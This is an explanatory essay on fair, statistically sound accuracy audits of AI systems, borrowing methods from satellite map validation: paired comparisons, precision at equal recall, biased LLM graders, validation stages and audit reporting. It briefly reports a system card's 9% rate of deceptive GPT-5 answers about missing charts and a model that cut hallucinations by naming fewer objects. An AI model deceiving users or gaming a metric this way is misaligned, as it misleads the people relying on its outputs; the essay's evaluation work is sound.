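Suppose a hospital is choosing between two systems that read X-rays. One vendor reports 92% accuracy and the other 89%. If these figures come from different samples, they are weak evidence about which system is better. One vendor's sample may have included more obvious fractures, or its graders may have accepted vaguer answers.

Map users have had the same problem. Tyukavina and colleagues describe early attempts to compare global maps by converting their published error matrices to a common set of classes. Each matrix relied on different reference labels, so it remained unclear how the maps would have compared if they had been assessed against the same labels.

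A comparison is fairer when both systems answer the same questions about the same inputs and are graded against the same reference labels. The labels still have to be accurate, since correcting POPE's labels changed the models' ranking.

### Paired comparison

When auditors test systems A and B on separate random samples, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

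Part of this uncertainty arises because one system may get an easier sample than the other. Using the same questions for both removes most of it. If only A is right on b of the n questions, and only B is right on c of them, the difference d and its standard error are

d = (b − c) / n

SE = √( ((b + c)/n − d²) / n )

Here are invented results for 400 questions.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
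| A right | 334 | 26 | 360 |
| A wrong | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| **Total** | 344 | 56 | 400 |

System A is right 90% of the time and system B 86%, a difference of 4 points. With separate samples of 400 questions, the margin of error would be ±4.5 points, so the systems might be equally good. Because both systems answered the same questions, the results can be paired, which reduces the margin to ±2.9 points and puts A ahead by between 1.1 and 6.9 points. Separate samples would need about 950 questions for each system to be as precise.

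The paired result shows a clear difference between the two systems, even though their separate confidence intervals, 87.1% to 92.9% and 82.6% to 89.4%, overlap. Readers often mistake such an overlap for evidence that there is no real difference.

For scores that are not simply right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an equivalent formula that uses the correlation ρ between the two systems' scores:

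SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B)

Pairing therefore helps most when the systems tend to fail on the same questions. If several questions concern one image, the auditor should add up the differences for each image and base the margin on how much these totals vary. Ignoring this grouping can make the margin far too small. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for the grouping by passage tripled the standard error of a single model's score.

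Questions that both systems get right, or both get wrong, do not affect the difference in their accuracy. With yes-or-no questions, this happens whenever the systems give the same answer, so the auditor can leave those questions unlabelled. At the rates in the table, the systems would disagree on about 360 of 4,000 questions. Labelling only those 360 would narrow the margin on the difference to ±0.9 points, but would not reveal either system's accuracy. For maps, Tyukavina and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily where the maps disagree, rather than only there.

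A system may also answer the same question differently on another run. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated the smallest difference between two typical language models that a test of 164 programming problems can detect. This was about 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging over many answers to each problem. Repeated runs cannot replace a larger sample, however, because they do not show how the result would change with other questions.

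Comparing many systems produces chance findings, just as comparing many groups does. Among ten equally accurate systems, about two of the 45 pairs would differ significantly at the usual 5% level.

### Systems that say different amounts

When two systems freely describe the same photograph, they make different claims, so the auditor can pair results by image but not by claim. One system can also look more accurate just by saying less. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) reports an experiment in which training a model to minimise its rate of invented objects cut its recall from 71.3% to 20.6%, because the model learned to name fewer objects.

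The same thing can happen less obviously. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) compared LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, with four versions that other researchers had trained to hallucinate less. Across 500 photographs, all four made fewer wrong mentions of objects, but they also found fewer of the objects that were there.

To separate the two effects, Lee made the original model end its descriptions earlier and earlier until its recall fell to that of each trained version. The last column shows how much of each version's improvement remained at equal recall.

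| Model | Wrong object mentions | Recall | Words per description | Fewer wrong mentions than original | The same at equal recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.4% | 80.5% | 90 | | |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 93 | 11.0 points | 4.3 points |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 78 | 10.5 points | 2.4 points |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 75 | 8.9 points | 1.3 points |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 84 | 2.3 points | −1.5 points |

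On these photographs and another 500, stopping early reproduced 58% to 86% of the improvement for the first three versions. The remaining advantage was clear for RLAIF-V and CHAIR-DPO, but small for CSR and undetectable for HA-DPO. Stopping early explained only 20% of RLAIF-V's improvement on AMBER, a different benchmark on which RLAIF-V lost little recall.

Comparing descriptions of equal length would have missed most of this. Matching word counts reproduced at most 24% of the improvement, because the trained versions still wrote long descriptions but kept mentioning objects they had already named. An auditor should therefore compare precision at equal recall, or at least publish both figures for each system.

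Precision is a ratio whose denominator differs between the systems, so the formula for paired questions does not apply. Lee instead used a *bootstrap*, which draws images at random from the sample, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original. It then recalculates both systems' results on those images and records the difference. Lee repeated this 1,000 times and took the middle 95% of the differences as the confidence interval.

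Measuring only recall creates the opposite problem. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) warns against measuring hallucination by how many listed things a description mentions, because wordy models would look better just by mentioning more.

The auditor can also set in advance which facts a description should cover. *CAPEval* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) uses a checklist of facts for each of 300 images. An automated grader marks whether a description gets each fact right, gets it wrong or leaves it out. *Coverage* is the share of facts mentioned, rightly or wrongly, and *precision* is the share of mentioned facts that are right. The smallest InternVL3.5 model had slightly higher coverage than the 8B version (48.3% against 46.5%) but lower precision. This precision differs from precision over all claims, because an invented dog doesn't lower it if no fact on the checklist concerns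 a dog.

Asking both systems the same closed questions makes them address the same things, but one system may still say "yes" more readily. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) reports that most of the existing methods it tested on POPE's yes-or-no questions raised precision but noticeably lowered recall. A comparison therefore needs to report both precision and recall, even when the questions are fixed.

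### How a shared correction reversed a comparison

An automated grader may judge one system's answers more accurately than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies what happens when evaluators measure a grader's sensitivity and specificity on one model's answers and then use those values to correct the scores of two models. With this approach, evaluators don't have to label a new model's answers.

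When both systems are corrected with the same grader rates, Rogan and Gladen's formula divides the difference in their raw scores by the grader's informedness (sensitivity plus specificity minus one). Suppose systems A and B are both right 80% of the time, and the grader fails half of the wrong answers from each. It passes 95% of B's right answers but only 75% of A's, perhaps because A's explanations are unclear. The raw scores are then 86% for B and 70% for A. Correcting both with the rates measured on B divides the 16-point gap by 0.45, so two equally accurate systems appear to be about 36 points apart.

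In general, the error in A's corrected accuracy is

(θ_A × Δq₁ − (1 − θ_A) × Δq₀) / J_B

where θ_A is A's true accuracy, Δq₁ and Δq₀ are the grader's sensitivity and specificity on A minus those on B, and J_B is its informedness on B. A weak grader therefore magnifies any difference in how well it judges the two systems.

Fiedler first tested this in simulations where model B was 5 points more accurate than model A and the grader's sensitivity equalled its specificity. One set of simulations varied the grader's informedness on A while keeping it 0.05 higher on B. The shared correction gave intervals that missed the true difference too often, even with a moderately good grader. The other set kept the grader's informedness on A at 0.3, so the grader was right about A 65% of the time, and gradually raised its informedness on B. Once the gap in informedness reached 0.3, the shared correction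 gave a difference further from the truth than the raw scores did. The tuned difference estimator, with labels for each model's own answers, remained reliable throughout.

A test on real answers gave worse results. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on maths and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a text-only multiple-choice test. Two larger models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded each answer by reading the model's reasoning without its final choice. The answer key determined which answers were actually correct. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for the comparison. The shared correction used only Qwen's calibration answers, to simulate a company that has labels for its existing model but not for a new one.

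The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

| Method | Biology, graded by Mistral | Biology, graded by Gemma 4 | Maths, graded by Mistral | Maths, graded by Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 | −4.6 | −3.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared rates | −33.0 | −21.8 | −8.9 | −5.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate rates | −0.2 | −6.6 | −3.7 | −0.8 |
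| Tuned difference estimator | +14.2 | +13.3 | −0.7 | −0.4 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction made it look much worse than Qwen. With Mistral as the grader, the 95% interval put Gemma 19.4 to 49.3 points behind, so the wrong conclusion looked certain. Mistral passed 98.8% of Qwen's right answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Its informedness was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma, where it was barely better than guessing.

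Using separate rates removed the false certainty but produced an interval from −63.5 to +52.8 points. The tuned difference estimator correctly put Gemma ahead but greatly overestimated its lead. The overestimate was nearly the same with both graders, so the likely cause is the random third they shared, on which Gemma may have done unusually well. When a grader is weak, this estimator relies almost entirely on the labelled answers.

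The maths results show that a shared correction can be misleading when two models are nearly tied. The grader's informedness did not differ significantly between the two models, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a lead that looked real. So failing to detect a difference in grader quality is not enough to justify sharing a correction.

Fiedler advises evaluators to report the grader's sensitivity, specificity and informedness for each model, and the difference in informedness with its confidence interval. This requires some labels for every model, which reduces the expected saving. If the grader is weak or uneven, evaluators should make a more cautious claim rather than pick the method with the most favourable result. The experiment did not involve images, but the arithmetic is the same for any pass-or-fail grader. Image graders become more lenient when an answer comes with a plausible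 explanation, so they could realistically be uneven when one system explains more than another.

### Validation stages

An accuracy assessment describes one version of a system and one population of inputs, and both can change. CEOS ranks satellite products by four validation stages, plus a stage 0 for products that nobody has assessed. The last column of the table applies these stages to AI systems.

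| Stage | For a satellite product | For an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assessors have compared it with reference data at a few places, typically fewer than 30. | Someone has checked a few dozen outputs. |
| 2 | They have used more places and published the results in a peer-reviewed journal. | Auditors have checked a probability sample and published the results, but with gaps in the method. |
| 3 | They have also followed agreed good practice and measured the errors well. | The audit reports errors by type of claim, with margins, and documents its methods fully. |
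| 4 | They update the stage 3 results for each new version or added year. | Auditors repeat the assessment when the model or its inputs change. |

The threshold of 30 places is very low, since checking 30 places on a map that is 80% accurate gives a margin of error of about ±14 percentage points. For land-cover maps, Tyukavina and colleagues expect a probability sample from stage 2 onwards, and they recommend stage 3 for every new global map and stage 4 for maps that receive updates. Only a few maps have reached stage 4 so far, largely because dedicated funding is scarce.

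### What to reuse after an update

When mapmakers reissue a map, the land may have changed since assessors labelled the sample places. Tyukavina and colleagues describe a way to update the sample without relabelling every place in it. Assessors revisit the places where a change-detection program flags a possible change, plus a random selection of the others to find changes the program missed. They also add sample places in areas of change and recalculate the inclusion probabilities. Tyukavina and colleagues still recommend revisiting every sample place after about five years.

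Reference labels for a stored photograph stay valid longer because the photograph does not change. Whether the rest of an AI audit can be reused depends on what has changed since it was done.

| Change | What the auditor can reuse | What the auditor needs afresh |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or prompt | Sampled inputs, reference labels and inventories | The system's answers, grades for new claims, and the grader's error rates |
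| New kind of input | Grading rules and results for the old kinds, if those inputs are otherwise the same | A probability sample of the new kind, with labels |
| Different mix of known inputs | Results for each kind | The current share of each kind |
| New automated grader | Human labels | The new grader's marks on every claim |

If a new camera will supply only 5% of a company's photographs, the auditor should give it its own stratum, because a random sample of 400 claims would include only about 20 from that camera.

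An auditor can reuse old strata to assess a new model version, but each input must keep its original weight. Suppose an earlier version reported a hazard in 2,000 of 100,000 photographs. The auditor sampled 250 of those, so each stands for eight, and 490 of the other 98,000, so each stands for 200. The new version reports hazards in 200 of the 250 photographs and is correct in 150 of them. It also reports hazards in five of the 490 and is correct in one. Unweighted counts give a precision of 151/205, or 74%. The weighted figure is (150 × 8 + 1 × 200) / (200 × 8 + 5 × 200), or 54%. Because five photographs affect the weighted figure so much, the auditor should sample more of the photographs that only the new version flags.

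Keeping old inputs also helps explain a change in accuracy. Suppose version 1 scored 92% on March's inputs and version 2 scores 89% on June's. If version 2 scores 94% on March's inputs, the new version is better despite its lower June score, and June's inputs are probably harder.

An unchanged score can also hide new errors, because an update may fix 30 answers and spoil 30 others. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts these two kinds of change separately when comparing a classifier's answers before and after an image is altered. The same comparison works for two versions of a model and shows users which answers they can no longer rely on.

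Wei and colleagues also looked for an easy way to find failures on new kinds of input. They digitally degraded images that 44 classifiers had labelled correctly, then ranked the images by the probability each classifier still gave the right class, lowest first. The top 20% of this ranking contained 67% of the failures that occurred when a camera photographed the images on a screen under mild conditions, and 45% of the failures for printed copies. Testing only these images would exaggerate the error rate, but an auditor could use the ranking to form strata.

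### Systems that report as events happen

Some mapping systems issue alerts, for example about illegal logging, and revise them as new satellite images arrive. Tyukavina and colleagues advise assessing all the alerts from a period such as a year, instead of the map at one moment. Besides the areas around the alerts, assessors should consider sampling places where the system withdrew an alert, because mistakes are more likely there.

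They also call for a measure of delay, such as the median time between an event and its alert. The delay includes the wait for a clear image and the time to process it. When the exact date of an event is unknown, assessors can use the midpoint between the last clear image without the change and the first image that shows it.

An auditor of an AI system that watches security cameras should save each alert as the system first issued it. If the system reports a fire at 14:02 and withdraws the report at 14:10, a log of only its final answers would omit the false alarm. If a fire starts at 14:00 and the system correctly reports it at 14:10, the auditor should count the report as correct but ten minutes late.

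### How public test sets lose their independence

Shared reference labels make systems easier to compare and save each team from producing its own. Tyukavina and colleagues favour publishing them, but warn that mapmakers must not train on them, because the labels would then no longer be independent of the maps. The questions and answers of a public test may also enter an AI system's training data by accident, in which case a high score may reflect memorised answers.

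Developers can make a test less reliable without training on it if they use it to choose between versions of a system. Suppose a team tries 20 versions on the same 400 questions and keeps the one with the best score. If every version is really 90% accurate and their errors are independent, the best will score about 93% by luck. Versions of one system usually share many errors, which makes the effect smaller, but the best score will still tend to overstate that version's accuracy.

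A team can use a public set during development and have an outside auditor draw a private sample for the final assessment. Once the auditor publishes that sample so that others can check the labels, the next assessment needs a new one. To check whether an old test has become too easy, the auditor can collect new inputs from the same source, label them by the same rules and compare the system's scores on the two sets. A much lower score on the new inputs suggests that the system has adapted to the old test, as long as the new inputs are no harder.

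## How published assessments measure up

Remote sensing has had detailed guidance on accuracy assessment since the late 1990s, but mapmakers have mostly not been required to follow it, and several reviews have measured how many do. Assessments of AI claims are newer and fewer, but the same reporting standards can apply to them.

### How far mapmakers follow their own rules

Morales-Barquero and colleagues (2019), in *Trends in Remote Sensing Accuracy Assessment Approaches*, examined 282 papers from remote sensing journals, published from 1998 to 2017, about maps of land or the seabed. They called an assessment reproducible if it had a probability sample, a complete error matrix, and an adequate description of the reference data and sampling unit.

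| What the paper included | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Probability sample | 54% |
| Error matrix | 56% |
| Overall accuracy with a confidence interval | 14% |
| Everything needed to be reproducible | 32% |

In another 11% or so, they could not work out how the sample had been drawn. The gap between 54% and 32% means that about four in ten of the papers with a probability sample failed only on reporting. These papers had the sample, which takes a lot of work to produce, but left out a table or a description. Similarly, half of the papers from 2012 onwards still reported kappa, although leaving it out takes no effort.

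*A review of accuracy assessment for object-based image analysis* (Ye, Pontius and Rakshit, 2018) covered 209 articles on maps built from shapes such as fields and buildings instead of single pixels. According to its abstract, a third of the articles failed to give enough information about matters such as the sampling scheme and sample size, which suggests that about two-thirds did. Stehman and Foody instead cite the review as finding that only a third described how the sample was selected. The abstract is the safer source for what the review found, though the two statements may count different things, since an article can name a sampling scheme without explaining how the sample was drawn.

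Newer methods have not brought better reporting. *Accuracy Assessment in Convolutional Neural Network-Based Deep Learning Remote Sensing Studies* (Maxwell, Warner and Guillén, 2021) surveyed 100 randomly chosen papers that used deep learning, the many-layered neural networks behind most modern image recognition. Few had a complete error matrix, and even fewer had one that estimated the real proportions of the classes in the mapped area. *Convolutional Neural Network*, Maxwell's online summary of the second part of the study, adds that 12 of the papers gave a single label to each whole image. Five of those 12 published a matrix, all rescaled as if every class were equally common. However, deep learning papers often test a model on new regions, dates or sensors, which gives some idea of how well it will work elsewhere.

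The producers of the best-known global maps do somewhat better. Tyukavina and colleagues list 12 recent ones and judge the validation method well described for most, but they found the validation data fully available for only three. The data were unavailable for seven, including the two multi-class maps that had reached the highest validation stage. They also place one map at stage 3, although their description of that stage requires a probability sample and they note that the map's reference data were not one.

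Under the CEOS stages, peer review counts as an independent check on an assessment. All 282 papers in the first review appeared in journals, so many reviewers and editors evidently did not insist on the basics. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026) repeats the older advice that stratified random sampling is a good general-purpose design. None of these reviews tested what would make authors follow the guidance. But an editor can see in a minute whether a paper has an error matrix and a confidence interval, so requiring them at submission would probably achieve more than another set of guidelines.

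CEOS has a mild form of enforcement. It keeps a public list of maps validated to at least stage 2, and it can leave out a map whose sampling is flawed or whose method is poorly described. Buyers of AI systems have more power. A hospital, for example, can write the reporting requirements into its contract and refuse to pay for a system that doesn't meet them.

### What a report has to contain

Stehman and Foody list the sampling details that an assessment must document, and Tyukavina and colleagues add requirements for labels, analysis and data. The right-hand column shows these requirements adapted to AI claims.

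| Part | For a map | For AI claims |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The region and dates that the map covers | The system version, settings and prompts, and the inputs and period covered |
| Selection | How assessors randomised the draw, and the inclusion probabilities | The same, for inputs and for claims within each output |
| Strata and clusters | How assessors formed them, each stratum's share of the area, and the reason for each sample size | The same, with shares of claims instead of area |
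| Missing units | The percentage without a label, and any places moved or replaced | Failed outputs, claims that nobody could judge, and any replacements |
| Reference labels | The data, the labelling procedure, the definition of agreement and what interpreters knew | The same, plus the measured error rates of any automated grader |
| Results | An error matrix in shares of area, and user's and producer's accuracy with standard errors | Precision for each type of claim, and recall if there is an inventory, with margins of error |
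| Data | The evidence and label for every sampled place | Every sampled claim with its input, weight and marks |

The last row still applies when data are confidential. Tyukavina and colleagues suggest sharing the data without coordinates when locations are private. A hospital that cannot publish scans could likewise publish each claim's type, sampling weight and marks. Outsiders could not check the labels without the scans, but they could recalculate every error rate and see how often the graders disagreed.

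### An audit of machine-written captions

Developers train image generators on pictures paired with captions, which other AI models now often write. In *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026), Oh, Park and colleagues released AI-written captions for about 490 million images and audited samples of them against captions others had published for the same images.

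They used only the first 64 words of each caption, the "matched budget" of the title, so that longer captions would not have an advantage. A large model from the Qwen family listed the claims in those words and sorted them into eight types. The same Qwen model and Google's Gemma 4 31B then checked each claim against the image and marked it as supported, unsupported or uncertain. Seven unpaid volunteers checked a much smaller sample. The table shows the results for 4,494 images from CC12M, a collection of pictures from the web. It leaves out five human judgments that were not yes, no or uncertain.

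| Captions | Claims per caption | Unsupported, Qwen | Unsupported, Gemma | Human judgments: yes / uncertain / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | 15.2 | 3.0% | 6.6% | 87 / 22 / 0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 10.8 | 6.9% | 9.7% | 33 / 10 / 2 |
| PixelProse | 12.6 | 12.9% | 16.1% | 23 / 9 / 6 |
| Qwen3-VL (short captions) | 6.4 | 1.4% | 2.8% | 14 / 5 / 1 |

**Population and sampling.** Comparing captions for the same images is a strong design, and Oh and colleagues account for their numbers carefully. For example, they report that 99 of 17,976 requests to list claims failed. They checked about 5,000 captions per set but do not explain how they picked them.

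The error rates also cover only part of the release. The audit left out four of the nine image collections, which contain about a quarter of the captions. The 64-word limit makes the comparison fairer, but it excludes most of the new captions' text in the other five collections, where they average 164 to 189 words. The excluded text probably includes many transcriptions of signs and labels, because the captioning model was instructed to put legible text at the end. Transcriptions had one of the highest error rates among the claims that were checked.

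Gemma rejected more than twice as many of the new captions' claims as Qwen did. Qwen belongs to the same family as the model that wrote those captions, so it may share some of that model's mistakes. The comparison between caption sets is more reliable than the error rates, since the four sets rank in the same order under both graders. The gap between the new captions and LLaVA-NeXT's is also similar, at 3.9 percentage points with one grader and 3.1 with the other.

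Oh and colleagues calculated standard errors by resampling whole captions, which correctly allows for claims in the same caption being wrong together. The standard error for the new captions is 0.1 points with Qwen and 0.2 with Gemma, but the two graders' results differ by 3.6 points. Uncertainty about the labels is therefore far greater than sampling uncertainty, and a reader who saw only one grader's figure and its standard error would be much too confident.

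**Human checks.** The procedure for the volunteers was good. They did not know which set a caption came from or how the models had marked it. They first judged whether the caption made the claim, with the image hidden, and then judged the claim against the image, with the caption hidden. The first step can catch mistakes by the model that listed the claims. For the new captions, volunteers agreed 95.5% of the time that the caption made the claim, but only 86.5% of the time that it was a single claim.

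The sample was too small to establish the error rate. Volunteers made 217 judgments on 137 claims, judging 80 of them twice. None of the 111 judgments about the new captions was a "no", but these covered only about 70 different claims, so a 4% error rate could have produced the same result. Volunteers were also uncertain in 20% of those judgments. Counting every uncertain claim as wrong gives 78% support, and counting them all as right gives 98%. Qwen's figure of 96% and Gemma's of 91% both fall within that range.

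Oh and colleagues present the human results as matching those of the automated graders. Qwen agreed with people on 84.8% of claims and Gemma on 84.2%, but these figures come from 43 claims and have a margin of error of about 19 points. They are also weak evidence that the graders can find errors, because only nine of the 217 human judgments were "no", far too few to estimate a grader's specificity. Of the clear yes-or-no judgments, 95% were "yes", so a grader that passed every claim would have agreed with nearly all of them.

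Publishing results by type of claim is one of the audit's main strengths. The next table covers only the new captions. The automated graders' figures combine all five audited collections, while the human judgments are from CC12M.

| Type of claim | Unsupported, Qwen | Unsupported, Gemma | Humans who said "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 2.9% | 5.3% | 12 of 15 |
| Attribute | 3.6% | 7.3% | 8 of 12 |
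| Relation | 4.2% | 9.1% | 11 of 14 |
| Count | 10.6% | 17.8% | 10 of 12 |
| Style | 3.8% | 4.4% | 14 of 16 |
| Camera | 4.3% | 6.9% | 16 of 16 |
| Lighting | 3.7% | 4.7% | 6 of 13 |
| Visible text | 6.3% | 17.2% | 10 of 13 |

Counts and visible text have the highest error rates with both graders, and the graders agree least on them. A developer who needs captions with accurate numbers would learn much more from these two rows than from the overall rate.

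The human column has too few claims to confirm the pattern. Six of 13 is 46%, with a margin of error of about 27 points. It does suggest a problem with claims about lighting, which the models accepted readily but people often could not confirm, perhaps because claims such as "soft, diffused light" have no clear test. The volunteers' sample also had roughly equal numbers of each type, so their overall percentages do not estimate the error rate of ordinary captions. Oh and colleagues label those percentages as unweighted, but they weighted the figures for agreement with the graders.

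In a separate experiment, Oh and colleagues had one model caption the same images twice, once with their own detailed instructions and once with a simple request for a detailed caption. On CC12M, their instructions raised the average number of claims in the first 64 words from 11.3 to 15.2. They also raised the share of unsupported claims, from 2.2% to 3.0% when measured with Qwen and from 4.5% to 6.6% when measured with Gemma. With Gemma's figures, the average number of unsupported claims in those 64 words rose from about 0.5 to about 1. Publishing this unfavourable result lets users decide whether the extra detail is worth the extra errors.

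**Released data.** The captions, code, prompts and summary results are public, so another team could run the same automated audit on different captions. The list of released results does not include the 217 human labels, which would add very little to the size of a release with 490 million captions. Those labels are the most important data for checking the audit, especially because Oh and colleagues were assessing their own product. They also acknowledge that the audit does not measure what the captions leave out.

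### What developers publish about their own models

Developers' system cards can report clear figures that don't measure how accurately a model describes what it is shown. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-5 gives a 9% rate of deceptive answers about missing charts, with a well-defined population and a useful comparison with an earlier model. But the test included no charts, so it cannot measure how often the model misreads one, which is what someone who uploads a chart needs to know.

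Saito and colleagues, working outside the company, came closer. They had people check GPT-5's sentences about images and broke the results down by type of error and type of image. But their error rate applies to the images the researchers chose, not to the images that users upload.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 describes a better way to choose the population. The company looked for deception by having the new model respond to real past conversations. The same method would suit visual claims. A developer could draw conversations that contain images at random, with users' permission, and split the new responses into claims. People would then check a random sample of each type of claim. The developer could publish the error rates and their margins of error without publishing any user's photographs.

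### What an assessment costs

The CEOS protocol recommends spending at least 30% of a project's budget on assessment, close to the third that Strahler and colleagues suggested in 2006. Tyukavina and colleagues want this money kept separate from the budget for training data, presumably because a team running late would otherwise spend it on improving the map.

Writing the captions took about 12,700 hours of computing on specialised chips. The automated part of the caption audit took on the order of 100 hours, less than 1% of that, and unpaid volunteers did the human part.

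A proper human check would have been affordable. Measuring an error rate of about 5% to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,825 claims from separate captions. If two people each spent three minutes on every claim, the work would take about 180 hours and cost about $5,500 at $30 an hour. Writing the captions would cost $38,000 if chip time costs $3 an hour, so checking would make up about an eighth of the combined bill. Resolving disagreements and checking more claims of the rarer types would add to the cost.

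A fixed percentage is only a rough guide, however, because the number of checks depends on the margin of error and on how many types of claim need their own results. Auditing 490 million captions therefore costs little more than auditing one million from the same source. Thirty percent of a large AI model's training cost would pay for far more checks than one audit needs, while 30% of a small clinic's software budget might not pay for enough. It makes more sense to work out how many checks are needed for the decision the audit has to support, and then price them. The CEOS figure still suggests that 1% may be too little.

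### Whether a benchmark is enough

Many developers would consider a public benchmark sufficient because it already has inputs and labels, costs almost nothing to run, and shows which model is better. Maxwell and colleagues accept that ranking methods is a legitimate use of accuracy figures, but they distinguish it from finding a method's strengths and weaknesses and from predicting how it will perform in practice. Predicting performance in practice requires test data that resemble the data the method will be used on.

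Maxwell illustrates the difference with SAT-6, a benchmark of small aerial images in six classes. Bare ground is common in the benchmark but rare around Chesapeake Bay on the American east coast. The table shows how one classifier's results would change if the classes were as common as they are in that region and its error rates for each true class stayed the same.

| | Benchmark proportions | Chesapeake Bay proportions |
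|---|---|---|
| Share that is really bare ground | 22.7% | 0.3% |
| Recall for bare ground | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Precision for bare ground | 99.7% | 76.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The classifier mistakes only 0.37% of grassland for bare ground. But the region has more than 80 times as much grassland as bare ground, so nearly a quarter of the reported bare ground is something else, almost all of it grassland. Overall accuracy rises slightly, so neither it nor recall reveals the problem.

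A benchmark is enough for a team that only wants to choose between two models for further development, provided the labels are good and the team doesn't rely on small differences in score. But a hospital can't use a benchmark score to work out how many of next month's reports will be wrong.

If the developer publishes the whole error matrix, a buyer can reweight it with the class proportions in their own data, as Maxwell did using an existing map of the region. This is more informative than the benchmark score alone and takes less work than a full audit. A clinic could estimate its proportions by having someone label a few hundred of its scans, although a very rare finding would take more. But to learn whether its scans are as easy to read as the benchmark's, the clinic would have to check the system's claims about them.
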